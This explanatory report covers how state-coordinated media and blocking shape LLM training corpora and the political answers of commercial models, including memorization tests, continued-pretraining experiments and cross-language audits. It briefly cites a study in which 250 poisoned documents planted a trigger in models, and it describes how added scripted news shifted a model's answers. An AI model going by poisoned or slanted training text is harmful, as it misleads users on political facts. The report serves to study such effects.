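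The real difference in access may be smaller, because a site can reject a crawler without mentioning it in robots.txt. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested home pages as Anthropic's ClaudeBot, 24.8% of the reputable sites and 25.6% of the misinformation sites refused the request. Under another Anthropic name, Anthropic-AI, the figures were 18.0% and 10.2%.

Since then, some large publishers have begun to refuse every crawler they have not approved. Dow Jones, which publishes The Wall Street Journal, did so in May 2026 (Deck, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots*). About 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publishers, including Reuters, now have such a policy. Refusals are less common on the web as a whole. AnswerIndex could read the robots.txt files of 6,368 of the 10,000 most visited sites, and 17.8% of these refused CCBot on 25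 November 2026 (*llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index*, 2026).

A publisher that refuses crawlers may still sell its text. The Wall Street Journal allows three OpenAI crawlers, and OpenAI has a licensing deal worth more than $250 million with the newspaper's parent company. So the refusals matter most to developers who depend on Common Crawl and can't pay for licences.

These counts don't measure state media directly. Media Bias/Fact Check mainly covers English-language outlets, and misinformation sites are a different category from state news agencies. The counts also don't separate out Russian, Persian or Chinese outlets. An exiled outlet with few subscribers might well admit every crawler, since a chatbot could bring its reporting to people who can't open its site.

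### Matching scripted articles to a Chinese corpus

For their first study, Waight and colleagues combined the 530,694 scripted articles with 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought and carries approved news. Removing duplicates and cleaning the text left about 622,000 articles. They compared these with the 189 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens in 167 languages. Its developers had built it from mC4 and OSCAR, another corpus based on Common Crawl, and removed duplicates.

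The comparison uses sequences of five consecutive words, as MinHash does in FineWeb2, but with a different formula. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the numbers of times that sequence i occurs in two documents, their cosine similarity is

Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

If no sequence occurs twice in the same document, this is the number of shared sequences divided by √(m × n), where m and n are the numbers of sequences in the two documents. Waight and colleagues counted two documents as a match if the result was at least 0.2.

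A scripted article with 400 sequences and a web page with 1,600 match if they share at least 160 sequences, or 40% of the script. This threshold is 20% of 800, the square root of 400 × 1,600. With 160 shared sequences, their similarity by the measure MinHash uses is only 160 out of 1,840, or 0.09, so deduplication with FineWeb2's settings would almost never treat them as copies.

The threshold is lenient because a web page usually contains menus, advertisements and other articles as well as the copied text. To check it, two research assistants read a sample of pairs and judged whether one text was copied from the other or both were copied from a third. For pairs with a similarity between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant saw copying in 85.6% of cases and the other in 94.8%. The rates were higher for more similar pairs. The assistants also found that most matched pages were not reprints of the whole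 article, and many were collections of items on different subjects.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. The rate was about the same for documents about football or the weather, but it ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword, for documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions. Matching documents can therefore be a small share of the whole corpus but a large share of a model's training text about one politician. Ruwiki's altered articles are similarly few and concentrated on Ukraine.

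News publishers' refusal to be crawled can't explain these figures, because the newest part of CulturaX dates from January 2023, before most publishers had begun to exclude CCBot. If independent Chinese-language outlets have since excluded it too, the state's share of newer corpora could be higher, but this work doesn't include a count on a newer corpus.

### How state text compares with Wikipedia

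The best-known result is that state-coordinated documents outnumber those from Chinese Wikipedia by about 41 to 1. Of the simplified Chinese documents, 1.64% were state-coordinated and 0.0402% had a Wikipedia address. By the same method, state-coordinated documents outnumber those from all of Baidu's sites, including Baidu Baike, by 16 to 1.

This comparison undercounts Wikipedia text, because it counts state text wherever it appears but Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia's own site. Deduplication may also have removed some Wikipedia articles and kept copies from other sites. Waight and colleagues therefore also matched the text of 745,640 Chinese Wikipedia articles to CulturaX by the same five-word method. They found matches in 0.13% of documents, which made state-coordinated text about 12 times as common as Wikipedia text. This figure is better, but it may still overstate the difference in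 a model's training data, since developers often add Wikipedia separately from its download files.

### Most matches are not on state websites

Waight and colleagues next checked the sources of the matching documents against a list of 3,383 Chinese news sites and the government's domain, gov.cn. Only 12.2% of the matches came from these sites, compared with 7.64% of all Chinese documents in the corpus. The true share may be higher, because the list probably misses some sites.

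The ten sites with the most matches account for about 21,000 of the 3.1 million, less than 1%. Several are expected sources, such as the news agency Xinhua and a site run by the Party's Beijing committee. Others belong to a biotechnology company, a machine manufacturer and a service for reading fiction. Waight and colleagues do not explain why state text appeared on these sites. Some companies may post Party news, and some of the addresses could be scraper sites.

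If seven in eight matches are on other sites, foreign crawlers can still collect most of this text when a ministry blocks access to its own site. This limits how much geo-blocking can reduce state text in foreign corpora. CulturaX also contains government pages, with about 1.65% of its simplified Chinese documents coming from gov.cn or the courts' site, chinacourt.org. That share is close to the 1.64% match rate only by coincidence, since these are mostly different documents.

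Waight and colleagues think much of the matching text got into the corpus because standard official language had spread across the Chinese internet, rather than because crawlers collected the newspapers that printed the scripts. A match therefore doesn't prove that a page came from the state or supports it. For example, a page could match because an exile quoted a long passage from a speech to attack it.

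The method can also miss state text. It does not detect paraphrases or translations, and it misses a complete reprint when the page has more than 25 times as many sequences as the script, because the similarity then falls below 0.2. The two collections also leave out most ordinary state news. When Waight and colleagues instead used 7.2 million Xinhua articles and almost 90,000 transcripts of the main television news, they found higher match rates, including for football and the weather. No matching method can count the critical articles that censorship prevented people from writing.

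### Testing whether commercial models can recite state text

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues had to rely on what text those companies' models could reproduce. A language model can reproduce some of its training text word for word, especially text that appeared many times. The researchers used lasso regression, a statistical method that keeps only the most predictive features, to find 20-word phrases that distinguish state-coordinated documents from other Chinese web pages. They chose 1,000 of these phrases and another 1,000 that are typical of ordinary web pages.

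They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and set it to choose the most probable continuation at every step. They then counted how many characters one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's continuation into the real one, and divided by the length of the longer of the two. They counted a phrase as memorised if the result was below 0.4.

That limit allows for real differences. One phrase comes from the title of a Party decision on modernising "the national governance system and governance capability". The model gave the first 12 characters of the ending correctly, then replaced the last seven, which mean "on several major issues", with the start of a different sentence. Seven changes in 19 characters is a ratio of 0.37, which is within the limit, so the phrase counted.

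The five models, three from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases. Their rates for the ordinary phrases were no higher. With a stricter limit of 0.2, the rate for state phrases fell by about half.

A model might also complete a phrase because there is only one natural way to end it. As Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?* points out, reproducing a text does not necessarily prove that a model memorised it. To test this, Waight and colleagues searched 9.5 million CulturaX documents for different endings to the same ten words and calculated the entropy

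H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of cases with ending i. If there is only one ending, H is zero. This was true of 44% of the ordinary phrases, many of which seem to be copyright notices and similar standard text, but of only 6.5% of the state phrases. The state phrases were therefore harder to guess, and the models still completed them at least as often. That is good evidence that the models had seen the phrases, but they could have seen them in a speech, a school essay or a critical article rather than in a scripted news story.

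In a harder test, Waight and colleagues took three consecutive sentences at random from each of the 6,499 articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed, and gave the models the first half of each passage. The models produced 50 completions close enough to count, covering 37 different passages. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus produced 26 of the 50, completing 0.4% of the passages it was tested on. In one case it reproduced a passage about the political education of legal officials without error.

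Some of the 50 are less convincing than others. Eight are messages of condolence from Xi Jinping after a plane fire in Moscow or the explosion in Beirut. These messages follow a fixed form, so a model that had read several could probably write another. The exact reproduction by Claude 3 Opus is harder to explain this way, and makes it likely that Anthropic's training data contained at least some complete scripted passages.

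Neither test can measure how much state text the training data contained. Models recite only a small part of their training data, and Waight and colleagues cite an estimate of 1% for an older model with 6 billion parameters. Waight and colleagues also excluded cases in which a model refused to continue, in some cases on grounds of copyright or the sensitivity of the subject.

The researchers later repeated the phrase test with models from 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website, reports that the newer and larger models had memorised more phrases. The size of the increase is uncertain because the test conditions changed. The researchers told the newer models to continue the text without comment and let them write up to 256 tokens instead of 64. Scoring used the best match anywhere in the answer, so longer answers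 had more chances to match. Comparing state and ordinary phrases within each model is more reliable, and most models still completed the state phrases more often.

### Pravda, RT and pages that models did not reproduce

These studies include no similar count for Russian or Persian. The closest Russian evidence concerns propaganda in English. In *Pravda in the pipeline* (April 2026), the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) audited Common Crawl for content from several state-linked operations. The largest of these is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has used AI tools to publish millions of items.

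In November 2024, Common Crawl's archive held 37 pages from the network's English-language site. A year later it held about 40,000. The site is easy to crawl because its robots.txt file points to a sitemap that lists its pages. DFRLab thinks Common Crawl also began giving the site higher priority. Even so, the number of pages on the site grew much faster than the number in the archive.

Forty thousand pages is about 0.002% of one monthly crawl, and these pages were spread over many crawls. DFRLab nevertheless expects them to affect what future models say about subjects important to Russian foreign policy. It cites a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, in which 250 documents were enough to make models of different sizes produce gibberish after a rare trigger phrase. But changing what a model says about the war in Ukraine is a different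 task, because the corpus also contains many other accounts of the war. The risk is greater for claims that hardly anyone else has written about.

DFRLab tried to test whether a model had learned the Pravda pages, using a method similar to the one for Chinese phrases. It gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model without post-training, the opening of a known article and checked whether the model continued with the rest. DFRLab could not determine this because the model's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles.

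The model reproduced almost word for word a January 2023 article by the Russian state outlet RT, which repeated a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times in 2023, which DFRLab considers the likely reason. However, this is only one article, and other websites may have copied it. DFRLab also did not compare it with RT articles that Common Crawl had archived only once.

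The result was different for RRN, a site belonging to the Russian influence operation Doppelgänger. Common Crawl archived nearly 10,000 of its pages in 2023, but DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any of its content. A site's presence in Common Crawl therefore doesn't mean that a model has learned its content. Meta removes duplicates and scores the quality of pages before training, and either step could have removed RRN. The model could also have trained on RRN's articles, but not often enough on any one of them to reproduce it.

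Some propaganda is lost even earlier, when pages are crawled. Glassbridge is a network of Chinese public relations firms whose websites pass off state media as local news. Many of its pages load their text only after a browser runs code, so the copies that DFRLab checked in Common Crawl contained no article text. Press releases on the same sites were readable, and the model could reproduce one from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN about a documentary on the Iraq War. But CGTN had also distributed it through PR Newswire, a large press release service, so the model may have learned it from another site.

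Researchers could use an open corpus to distinguish between these explanations. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its Olmo models, so a researcher could count the RRN pages in Common Crawl and check how many remain after each filter. If most remain, a model's failure to recite them is weak evidence about whether it has learned from them.

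## How the corpus tilts political answers

A model that can complete a phrase from a scripted Chinese article may still criticise the Chinese government when asked about it. In their remaining four studies, Waight and colleagues looked for an effect on models' political answers. In one, they trained a small model on more state text and compared its answers before and after. In the other three, they asked commercial models the same political questions in two languages.

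### Why the language of a question matters

Chinese and English use almost entirely different tokens, so other Chinese text is the best guide to the next token after a question in Chinese. English documents still have some influence, because a model does not learn each language separately. Waight and colleagues cite earlier findings that some of a model's parameters matter mainly for one group of languages. Models also answer factual questions more consistently across two languages if their vocabularies overlap.

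This gives more influence to whoever publishes in a language with little text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a corpus has 1,000 English documents about China's parliament, 10% of them favourable, and 100 Chinese ones, 60% of them favourable. The state then publishes another 100 favourable documents in Chinese. If the model drew only on documents in the language of the question, the favourable share of the documents behind its Chinese answers would rise from 60% to 80%, and its English answers would not change. If it drew on all the documents equally, the share behind every answer would rise from about 15% to 22%. Real models fall between these two cases.

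Waight and colleagues also tested this mechanism on a less ideological subject, childhood vaccination. They collected the official ages for 1,128 vaccine doses in 59 countries and asked three models for them in each country's main language. The models gave the American schedule between 64.8% and 77.8% of the time. Where a country's schedule differed from the American one, the answers depended on how concentrated the language's speakers were in that country. GPT-4o gave the country's own schedule about 8% of the time when 60% of the speakers lived there, and almost 17% of the time when 98% did. National text therefore affects answers in a way that national pride can't easily explain, but American text affects them more, even in other languages.

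### Further training on scripted news

Training a large model from scratch on several versions of a corpus would cost too much for most academic groups. Waight and colleagues instead continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, a Meta model trained on very little Chinese, separately on three sets of Chinese documents. The first contained scripted news. The second contained unscripted articles from the same state-controlled press, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length. The third was a random sample of CulturaX, excluding documents that resembled state-coordinated text.

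Each version of the model received 64,000 training examples of up to 512 tokens, or at most 33 million tokens. The researchers saved a copy after every 6,400 examples. They then trained every copy, and the original model, on the same 6,706 instructions, nearly all in English, so that they could answer questions. They asked each copy 144 questions in Chinese about China, and GPT-4o judged whether its answer or the original model's was more favourable.

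After only 6,400 examples of scripted news, the new answer was the more favourable one almost 80% of the time. The other two sets also made the answers more favourable, but by less. The table paraphrases the answers to two of the questions. The three further-trained versions had been given all 64,000 examples.

| Model | Is China an autocracy? | Are Chinese local elections fair and just? |
|---|---|---|
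| Original | Yes, power is concentrated in the central government | To a certain extent |
| Trained on general web text | Yes, under the leadership of the Communist Party | Yes, in a multi-party system with free voting |
| Trained on unscripted state-controlled news | No, it is a socialist state with a hybrid system | Yes, but with problems, such as candidates needing government approval |
| Trained on scripted news | No, it is a democracy | Yes, and the government strictly oversees them |

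On the first question, both kinds of newspaper text reversed the model's answer. On the second, the version trained on ordinary web text gave a more positive answer than the one trained on unscripted news, which mentioned that the government approves candidates. Two questions can't represent all 144, but these answers show that the three sets of text don't fall in a consistent order from critical to loyal.

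The 80% measures how often the answer became more favourable, not by how much, so a single added adjective could win a comparison. It may also partly reflect the model's initially poor Chinese, which training on any Chinese text would improve. The difference between the three sets is more informative, because the model got the same amount of training on each. When GPT-4o rated each answer without comparing it with the original model's, scripted news again had the largest effect.

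Scripted news had the strongest effect on answers to questions in simplified Chinese, the script of the training text. The effect spread most to traditional Chinese and Japanese, and less to Korean, in order of how many tokens they share with simplified Chinese. Answers in Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese changed less, and English answers about China also became somewhat more favourable. Vietnamese has many words borrowed from Chinese, but they are written in Latin letters, so a shared writing system seems to matter more here than shared words.

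### The same question in Chinese and in English

If commercial models learned from the same kind of text, they should give more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues tested this in a preregistered fourth study by asking GPT-3.5 questions in both languages. They translated each answer into the other language so that raters could compare each pair in one language without knowing which answer came from the Chinese question. Nine research assistants fluent in Chinese then chose the answer that was more positive about the leader, institution or country in the question.

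On the 70 questions about China, an average of 75.3% of the assistants chose the answer to the Chinese question. On 191 questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. But these questions tended to fall into two groups, one in which most assistants preferred the Chinese answer and one in which most preferred the English answer, so there were differences for some countries even though the average shows almost none.

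A larger test, which used AI judges and 828 questions about six countries, helps to explain the two groups. On China, the judge rated the answer to the Chinese-language question as more favourable in 72.6% of comparisons for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude 3 Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude 3 Opus. On Russia and North Korea, the figures ranged from 53.5% to 77.8%, depending on the model. The results for the United States and Britain showed no clear pattern. Chinese state media often defend friendly governments, so they could be one source of the more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea.

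Researchers' questions, such as "Is Xi Jinping a dictator?", may not resemble what people ask. The fifth study therefore took 822 questions that mentioned Xi or the Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users shared in return for free access. It added 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. Every model again gave more favourable answers in Chinese.

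Waight and colleagues estimated from a hand-checked sample that about 1.7% of the Chinese-language conversations in WildChat began with a question or request about Chinese politics. In nearly half of the political conversations in the sample, users asked ChatGPT to write something, such as a school essay, and in about 30% they asked for information or an opinion. A slant in an essay may spread further than one in a private answer, because the user gives the essay to someone else.

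### Press freedom in 37 countries

The sixth study extends the comparison beyond China. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language, so that one state's media policy could plausibly affect most of the text in that language. They asked about 134 questions per country in that language and in English, then had an AI judge choose the more favourable answer. They measured press freedom with the Reporters Without Borders index.

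The lower a country's press freedom, the more often the answer in its own language was more favourable than the answer in English. For the countries with the freest press, the two Claude models' answers differed little between languages, while the GPT models' answers tended to be less favourable in the national language. Six countries were in the lowest of the index's five categories: India, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Turkey, Turkmenistan and Vietnam. The study has thousands of questions but only 37 countries, and countries with little press freedom differ from the others in many ways besides their media.

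One such difference is the amount of text. Turkmen and Tajik have much smaller corpora than Danish or Italian, and a model might give blander or more polite answers in a language with less training text. To check this, the researchers asked about the United States and China in each of the 37 languages. If politeness were the explanation, answers about both countries should also have become more favourable as press freedom fell. They generally did not, although answers in the languages of less free countries were somewhat more favourable to China.

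The main result also held when the comparison language was Spanish or Chinese instead of English, except for Claude 3 Sonnet with Chinese. Questions about political leaders showed much smaller differences than questions about countries and institutions. Waight and colleagues think this is because Claude tends to avoid judging politicians. Another possible reason is that the leaders included up to two opposition figures per country, and praise for them is not praise for the government.

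### Newer models

The audited models were already old when the article appeared, so the researchers repeated these tests on newer ones, as they did with the phrase test. In *Model Audit*, on the project's website, all nine newer models, now including DeepSeek and Grok, give more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English. Solomon Messing, a co-author of the study, adds that newer models tend to be even more positive in Chinese than the earlier ones.

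That comparison between generations is uncertain because the method changed. Six AI models instead of one now judge most of the answers. The researchers also leave out any question that a model refused to answer in either language, whereas in the original study a refusal went to the judge like any other answer. *Cross-National Audit* reports that, in the rerun of the international study, leaving out refused questions removed 33.6% of the questions for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 2.5% for GPT-5.5.

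The new chart adds China to the original 37 countries. Across all 38, Messing reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and the advantage of the national language in current models. Squaring the correlation gives 0.79, so a straight line based on press freedom alone would account for about 79% of the variation in that advantage. This does not establish that press freedom causes the variation.

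A model can be strongly slanted even when its answers differ little between languages, as DeepSeek V4 Pro shows. Its Chinese answer about China was more favourable than its English one in only 59% of comparisons, because its English answers were already strongly favourable and described China's legal system as "fundamentally fair and just". Direct comparisons between models put its odds of giving a more favourable answer than an average model at about 40 to 1, or 40 comparisons out of 41.

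A company could also close the gap between languages by translating every question into English before answering it. Any slant in the English text would remain, along with any influence state media had on it. Waight and colleagues make a similar point, that removing the difference would remove a symptom of the influence but leave the influence in place.

### National sentiment as a rival explanation

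People may write more warmly about their own country than foreigners do. Chinese text would then be favourable to China even if the Publicity Department had no influence on it. This explanation is harder to rule out because the judge's question was which answer reflected more positively on the country, not on its government.

Waight and colleagues give two main reasons to think that national feeling isn't enough to explain the tilt. First, in the freest countries, answers in the national language are no more favourable to the country than answers in English, whereas national feeling should make Danish answers about Denmark, for example, more favourable than English ones. Second, in the training experiment, scripted articles had more effect than unscripted ones on similar subjects, although both came from Chinese newspapers.

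The first reply is good evidence against patriotism that is equally strong everywhere, but it does not rule out patriotism that varies with press freedom. Earlier research cited by Waight and colleagues also suggests that competing newspapers may print more bad news, so part of the pattern could come from unusually critical text in free countries. That would still be an effect of media institutions, but not of propaganda.

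The second reply shows that scripting matters, but the same experiment gives the rival explanation some support. Ordinary web text also made the model more favourable to China, even after the researchers removed everything that resembled state-coordinated media. Some of that text presumably expresses what its writers think, and some comes from people who know what a platform will delete. The experiment can't separate the two, and it may be impossible to separate them completely in a country where the state has shaped the news for decades.

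### AI judges and artificial training

Most of these results depend on a language model to judge the answers. In the original studies, GPT-4o judged OpenAI's models and Claude 3 Opus judged Anthropic's, so a judge sometimes assessed its own answers. Waight and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the Claude answers from the international study and got very similar results. In the Chinese study, they used human ratings to correct the AI judge's errors, and the results changed little. These checks, along with the use of nine assistants, make the Chinese result hard to attribute to the judge.

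The evidence for the other 37 languages depends more on AI, because GPT-4o translated the questions and answers and AI judges compared the answers. The researchers tested translation quality by translating questions into each language and back, and dropped languages in which GPT-4o did badly. A translation can pass this test and still sound warmer or more official than the original. The Claude results were somewhat weaker when the judge read both answers in the national language instead of English, though the differences between groups of countries remained. Human ratings in even a few of these languages, such as Turkish and Vietnamese, would be a useful check.

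The training experiment does not closely resemble how companies train models. The scripted news came at the end of pretraining, and models are more influenced by recent training text. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, written by the same researchers, advises caution for this reason. The scripted news was also far more concentrated than in CulturaX, where about 1.64% of the Chinese documents matched state-coordinated media. One version of the model was trained only on scripted news at that stage.

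In the researchers' checks, the result held for a newer Meta model, Llama 3.1 8B, and when they let training change fewer parameters. But the effect shrank when they translated the instructions used in the final stage of training into Chinese. Commercial developers train their models on instructions in many languages, so the effect on their models could be smaller too. The experiment is strong evidence that scripted text can move a model's answers in the expected direction, but it gives little indication of how far such text has moved ChatGPT's.

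### Adding state text is not the same as blocking

The experiment always added text and never removed or restored censored writing, so it does not isolate the effect of blocking. The difference between adding and removing text might seem unimportant if only the state's share of the corpus matters. In a corpus of 50 state documents and 50 independent ones, adding 50 state documents raises the state's share to 67%, and so does removing 25 independent ones.

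Removing independent text is no longer equivalent to adding state text when censorship is thorough. Removing all 50 independent documents raises the state share to 100%, which no amount of added state text could do. The model would then have no Chinese text from which to learn the independent account.

The international study comes slightly closer to measuring the effect of blocking. As a check, Waight and colleagues replaced the press freedom index with several measures from V-Dem, a research project on democracy, including how often a government filters or blocks sites to censor political information. The results were much the same. But governments that block websites also tend to control newspapers and punish critics, so 37 countries are too few to show which of these measures matters most.

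A better test would add Chinese-language reporting from outlets that China blocks as a fourth set of documents in the training experiment. Foreign crawlers can collect much of it. If a model trained on a mixture of scripted and blocked news gave clearly less favourable answers than one trained on scripted news alone, the difference would be an estimate of what a corpus loses when such outlets close.

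### Russian answers about the war in Ukraine

Neither Russia nor Iran is among the 37 countries, probably because Russian and Persian have many speakers elsewhere. Russian-language text also comes from Kazakhstan, Ukraine, Israel and Germany, so even complete control of the media inside Russia would leave much of it unaffected.

The broadest independent evidence on Russian comes from Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*. He gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash twenty statements about the war in 112 languages, and had each model rate its agreement ten times. The statements came in ten pairs. In one pair, for example, NATO's expansion bore substantial responsibility for the war, or Russia's expansionist policy did. The score for a language is

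balance = average agreement with pro-Russian statements − average agreement with pro-Ukrainian statements

and runs from −100 to 100. The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, but not equally.

| Language | Balance |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian | −70.49 |
| Swedish | −53.87 |
| Russian | −44.97 |
| Mandarin Chinese (simplified script) | −42.72 |
| Sango, a language of the Central African Republic | −27.31 |

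The 25.5-point gap between Ukrainian and Russian looks like the Chinese result, but most of it comes from Ukrainian's low score. Chupilkin also converted the language scores into country scores, which average −47.92. Ukrainian is 22.6 points below that average, and Russian is only 3 points above it. Mandarin is more favourable to Russia than Russian is. If Russian state media had tilted the models strongly, Russian would probably be near the top of the list, not close to the middle.

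In 35 countries with survey data, the models were also relatively more favourable to Russia in the languages of countries whose people viewed Russia more favourably (a correlation of 0.57). The models could be picking up what ordinary people write, or Russian messaging could have influenced both the people and the text. Chupilkin considers information warfare a possible cause, but did not trace any of the statements to training data.

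The Sango score may reflect the models' poor grasp of the language. There is very little text in Sango, so propaganda in it is unlikely to have moved three commercial models. A model that understands the statements poorly may give middling ratings to all of them, which brings the balance closer to zero and makes the model look sympathetic to Russia. Chupilkin's software generated and checked the translations automatically, which adds to the problem in small languages, though not much in Russian or Mandarin.

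*Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) compared models' preferences between countries in English, Chinese, Russian and French and concluded that these preferences did not depend heavily on language. This may not contradict the other findings. A model can choose the same side in every language but describe the other side more kindly in some of them, and a test that records only the choice would not detect the difference.

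Kamińska and Klynina (2026), in *Friend or Foe?*, tested Google's Gemma 3 and three models that other developers built from it: Lapa and MamayLM for Ukrainian users, and Saiga for Russian ones. They questioned the models in Ukrainian, Russian and English on ten disputed claims, including Russia's denial of the killings at Bucha. The Russian-oriented model rejected the Russian claims most firmly. A Ukrainian-oriented model rejected them least firmly when the questions were in Russian. Training in Ukrainian may have had little effect on that model's answers in Russian, as one would expect if text mostly affects answers in its own language. The nationality of a model's intended users is a poor predictor of its answers.

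### Persian answers about Iran

For Persian, the most detailed audit is Gazzetta's *The engine behind the answer* (August 2026), a joint project with ASL19's Factnameh. It put 36 questions in Persian and 12 in English to seven models with web search available. The subjects included the 2022 protests, the nuclear programme and compulsory hijab. An AI judge scored each answer 1 if it agreed with the Iranian state's account, 2 if it was balanced and 3 if it challenged that account.

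Only 88 of the 1,152 answers, or 7.6%, agreed with the state. Of these, 63 followed questions that used the state's vocabulary, for example by asking how Iran's enemies had exploited an event. When all seven models used the same search engine, their average scores were nearly identical, between 2.42 and 2.50. Gazzetta concludes that much of the apparent difference between models came from their search engines.

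These scores reflect search results as well as training, so they can't be compared with the Chinese ones. Gemini comes closest to a test of training data, because it used its own search for only 21% of the Persian questions and answered the rest from what it had learned in training. Its average score over both languages was still 2.42, closer to balanced than to challenging but well away from the state's account. A Claude model scored the answers, without human ratings as a check, and between 4% and 21% of questions received a different score when Gazzetta asked them again.

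The sources the models cited suggest why Persian may differ from Chinese. When the models used the shared search engine, 31% to 33% of each model's citations went to outlets funded by foreign governments, such as BBC Persian and Radio Farda. Less than 16% went to Iranian state, state-linked and licensed media combined. If foreign-funded outlets are as prominent in pretraining corpora as in these search results, Iran's government has much stronger competition in Persian than China's has in Chinese. Counting both groups of outlets in the Persian part of CulturaX or FineWeb2 would show whether foreign-funded outlets are that prominent.

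## Gaps and false claims in what models say

A model can describe a government warmly or coldly without getting a fact wrong, but a claim about whether Russian troops hold a particular village can be checked. This kind of slant probably builds up over many documents, whereas a false claim about one village can come from a single page.

### What happens when text is missing

Suppose police break up a strike in a provincial town after the town's only independent news site has closed. A model may leave the strike out of a summary of that year's protests, and readers won't notice. It may invent details, since it was pretrained to produce plausible text, whether or not its training data covers the event. Or it may repeat the only account in that data, perhaps a statement by the mayor.

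Omissions are the hardest of these to count because an audit for false statements doesn't detect them. They can also have causes other than missing training text. Reporters Without Borders (RSF) reports in *Controlling information in the age of AI* that three Chinese chatbots gave no information when it asked about Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner who died in detention in 2017. They replied that they could not answer for now and suggested changing the subject. A model that lacked text about Liu would be more likely to guess, so this looks like a rule against the topic rather than a gap in the corpus.

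A chatbot can produce the same false sentence by inventing it or by relying on a single source. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) consider it unlikely that different chatbots would invent the same falsehood independently. Matching false answers to an open question are therefore reasonable evidence that the chatbots drew on a source. They are weaker evidence when the question is yes-or-no, because it already contains the claim and the chatbot only has to agree.

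### Memory and live search

A chatbot with web access can search the web, read some of the results and base its answer on them. Those pages may not have been in its training data, so a false answer may come from a problem in the training data, in the search results, or in how the model weighs the two.

Blocking can affect both training data and search results, but at different speeds. If an exiled outlet closes, its old articles may stay in training corpora for years after they disappear from search results. A new propaganda site can appear in search results within days, long before any developer trains on it.

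Web access also changed how often chatbots answer. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, regularly tests the leading chatbots on false claims in the news. The technology site The Decoder reports that the chatbots repeated such claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% in August 2024, while the share of questions they didn't answer fell from 31% to zero. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) attributes the rise in repeated false claims to web access and to companies' decisions to let chatbots answer more questions.

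The doubling overstates how much worse the answers became. In 2024 the chatbots answered 69% of the questions and gave false answers to 18%, so 26% of their answers were false. That share later rose to 35%.

### Topics that only Kremlin-aligned sites cover

For its October 2026 brief *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*, the Global Disinformation Index wrote questions for Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about data voids, topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets hardly cover. Each model gave 128 answers about contested or false claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%.

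One question was whether Russia had taken control of the village of Volnoye in Ukraine. Russia's defence ministry had announced this in July 2026, but GDI says it had not happened. In one run, Mistral answered yes and cited the ministry without a caveat. Claude attributed the claim to the ministry and said it had found only Russian state media reports and no independent confirmation.

GDI counts both answers as repeating the claim, although Claude's is close to what a careful journalist would write. GDI also reports, in rounded figures, how the models treated the claims they repeated. The table converts those figures into shares of all 128 answers.

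| Treatment of the claim | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Did not repeat it | 30% | 29% |
| Repeated it, but flagged or contradicted it | 42% | 14% |
| Repeated it without judging it | 8% | 23% |
| Presented it as true | 20% | 34% |

The two models' headline figures are almost identical (70% and 71%), but their figures here are quite different (20% and 34%). The second pair is a better starting point for estimating how often a reader would be misled, though an answer that repeats a ministry's claim without comment can also mislead.

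The choice of questions makes all these rates high. GDI deliberately picked topics on which a search would find little except the Kremlin's version, so the test shows how the models behave in a data void, not how often users end up in one. If v is the share of users' questions that fall into such voids, the overall rate of false answers is

overall rate = v × (rate in voids) + (1 − v) × (rate elsewhere)

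Suppose that 1 question in 100 falls into a void, and that a chatbot presents false claims as true in 34% of its answers to those questions, as Mistral's did, and in 1% of its other answers. Its overall rate would be about 1.3%. The 1-in-100 and 1% figures are invented. Nobody outside the companies knows the real share of questions that fall into a void, and it could be much higher among people who follow the war closely.

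The 128 answers may also come from a small number of questions. GDI asked Mistral about Volnoye eight times and got answers in all four of the table's categories. If GDI repeated every question eight times, there were only 16 questions, and a few unusual topics could change the results a lot.

The wording may have made the void worse. Volnoye is the Russian form of a name that Ukrainian sources would normally write as Vilne, so searching for it is likely to favour Russian reports, even if Ukrainian ones exist.

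Most of this evidence concerns search rather than training. The Volnoye claim was only weeks old when Mistral repeated it in August, so it is very unlikely to have been in the model's training data. But search results alone don't determine the answer. When GDI barred Claude's search from 191 listed sites, those sites appeared in the results for 1 of 34 answers instead of 30, yet Claude agreed with the claim about as often in both conditions (10 and 13 of 34 answers). Other sites may have carried the same claims, though the sample is too small to rule out an effect from barring the listed sites.

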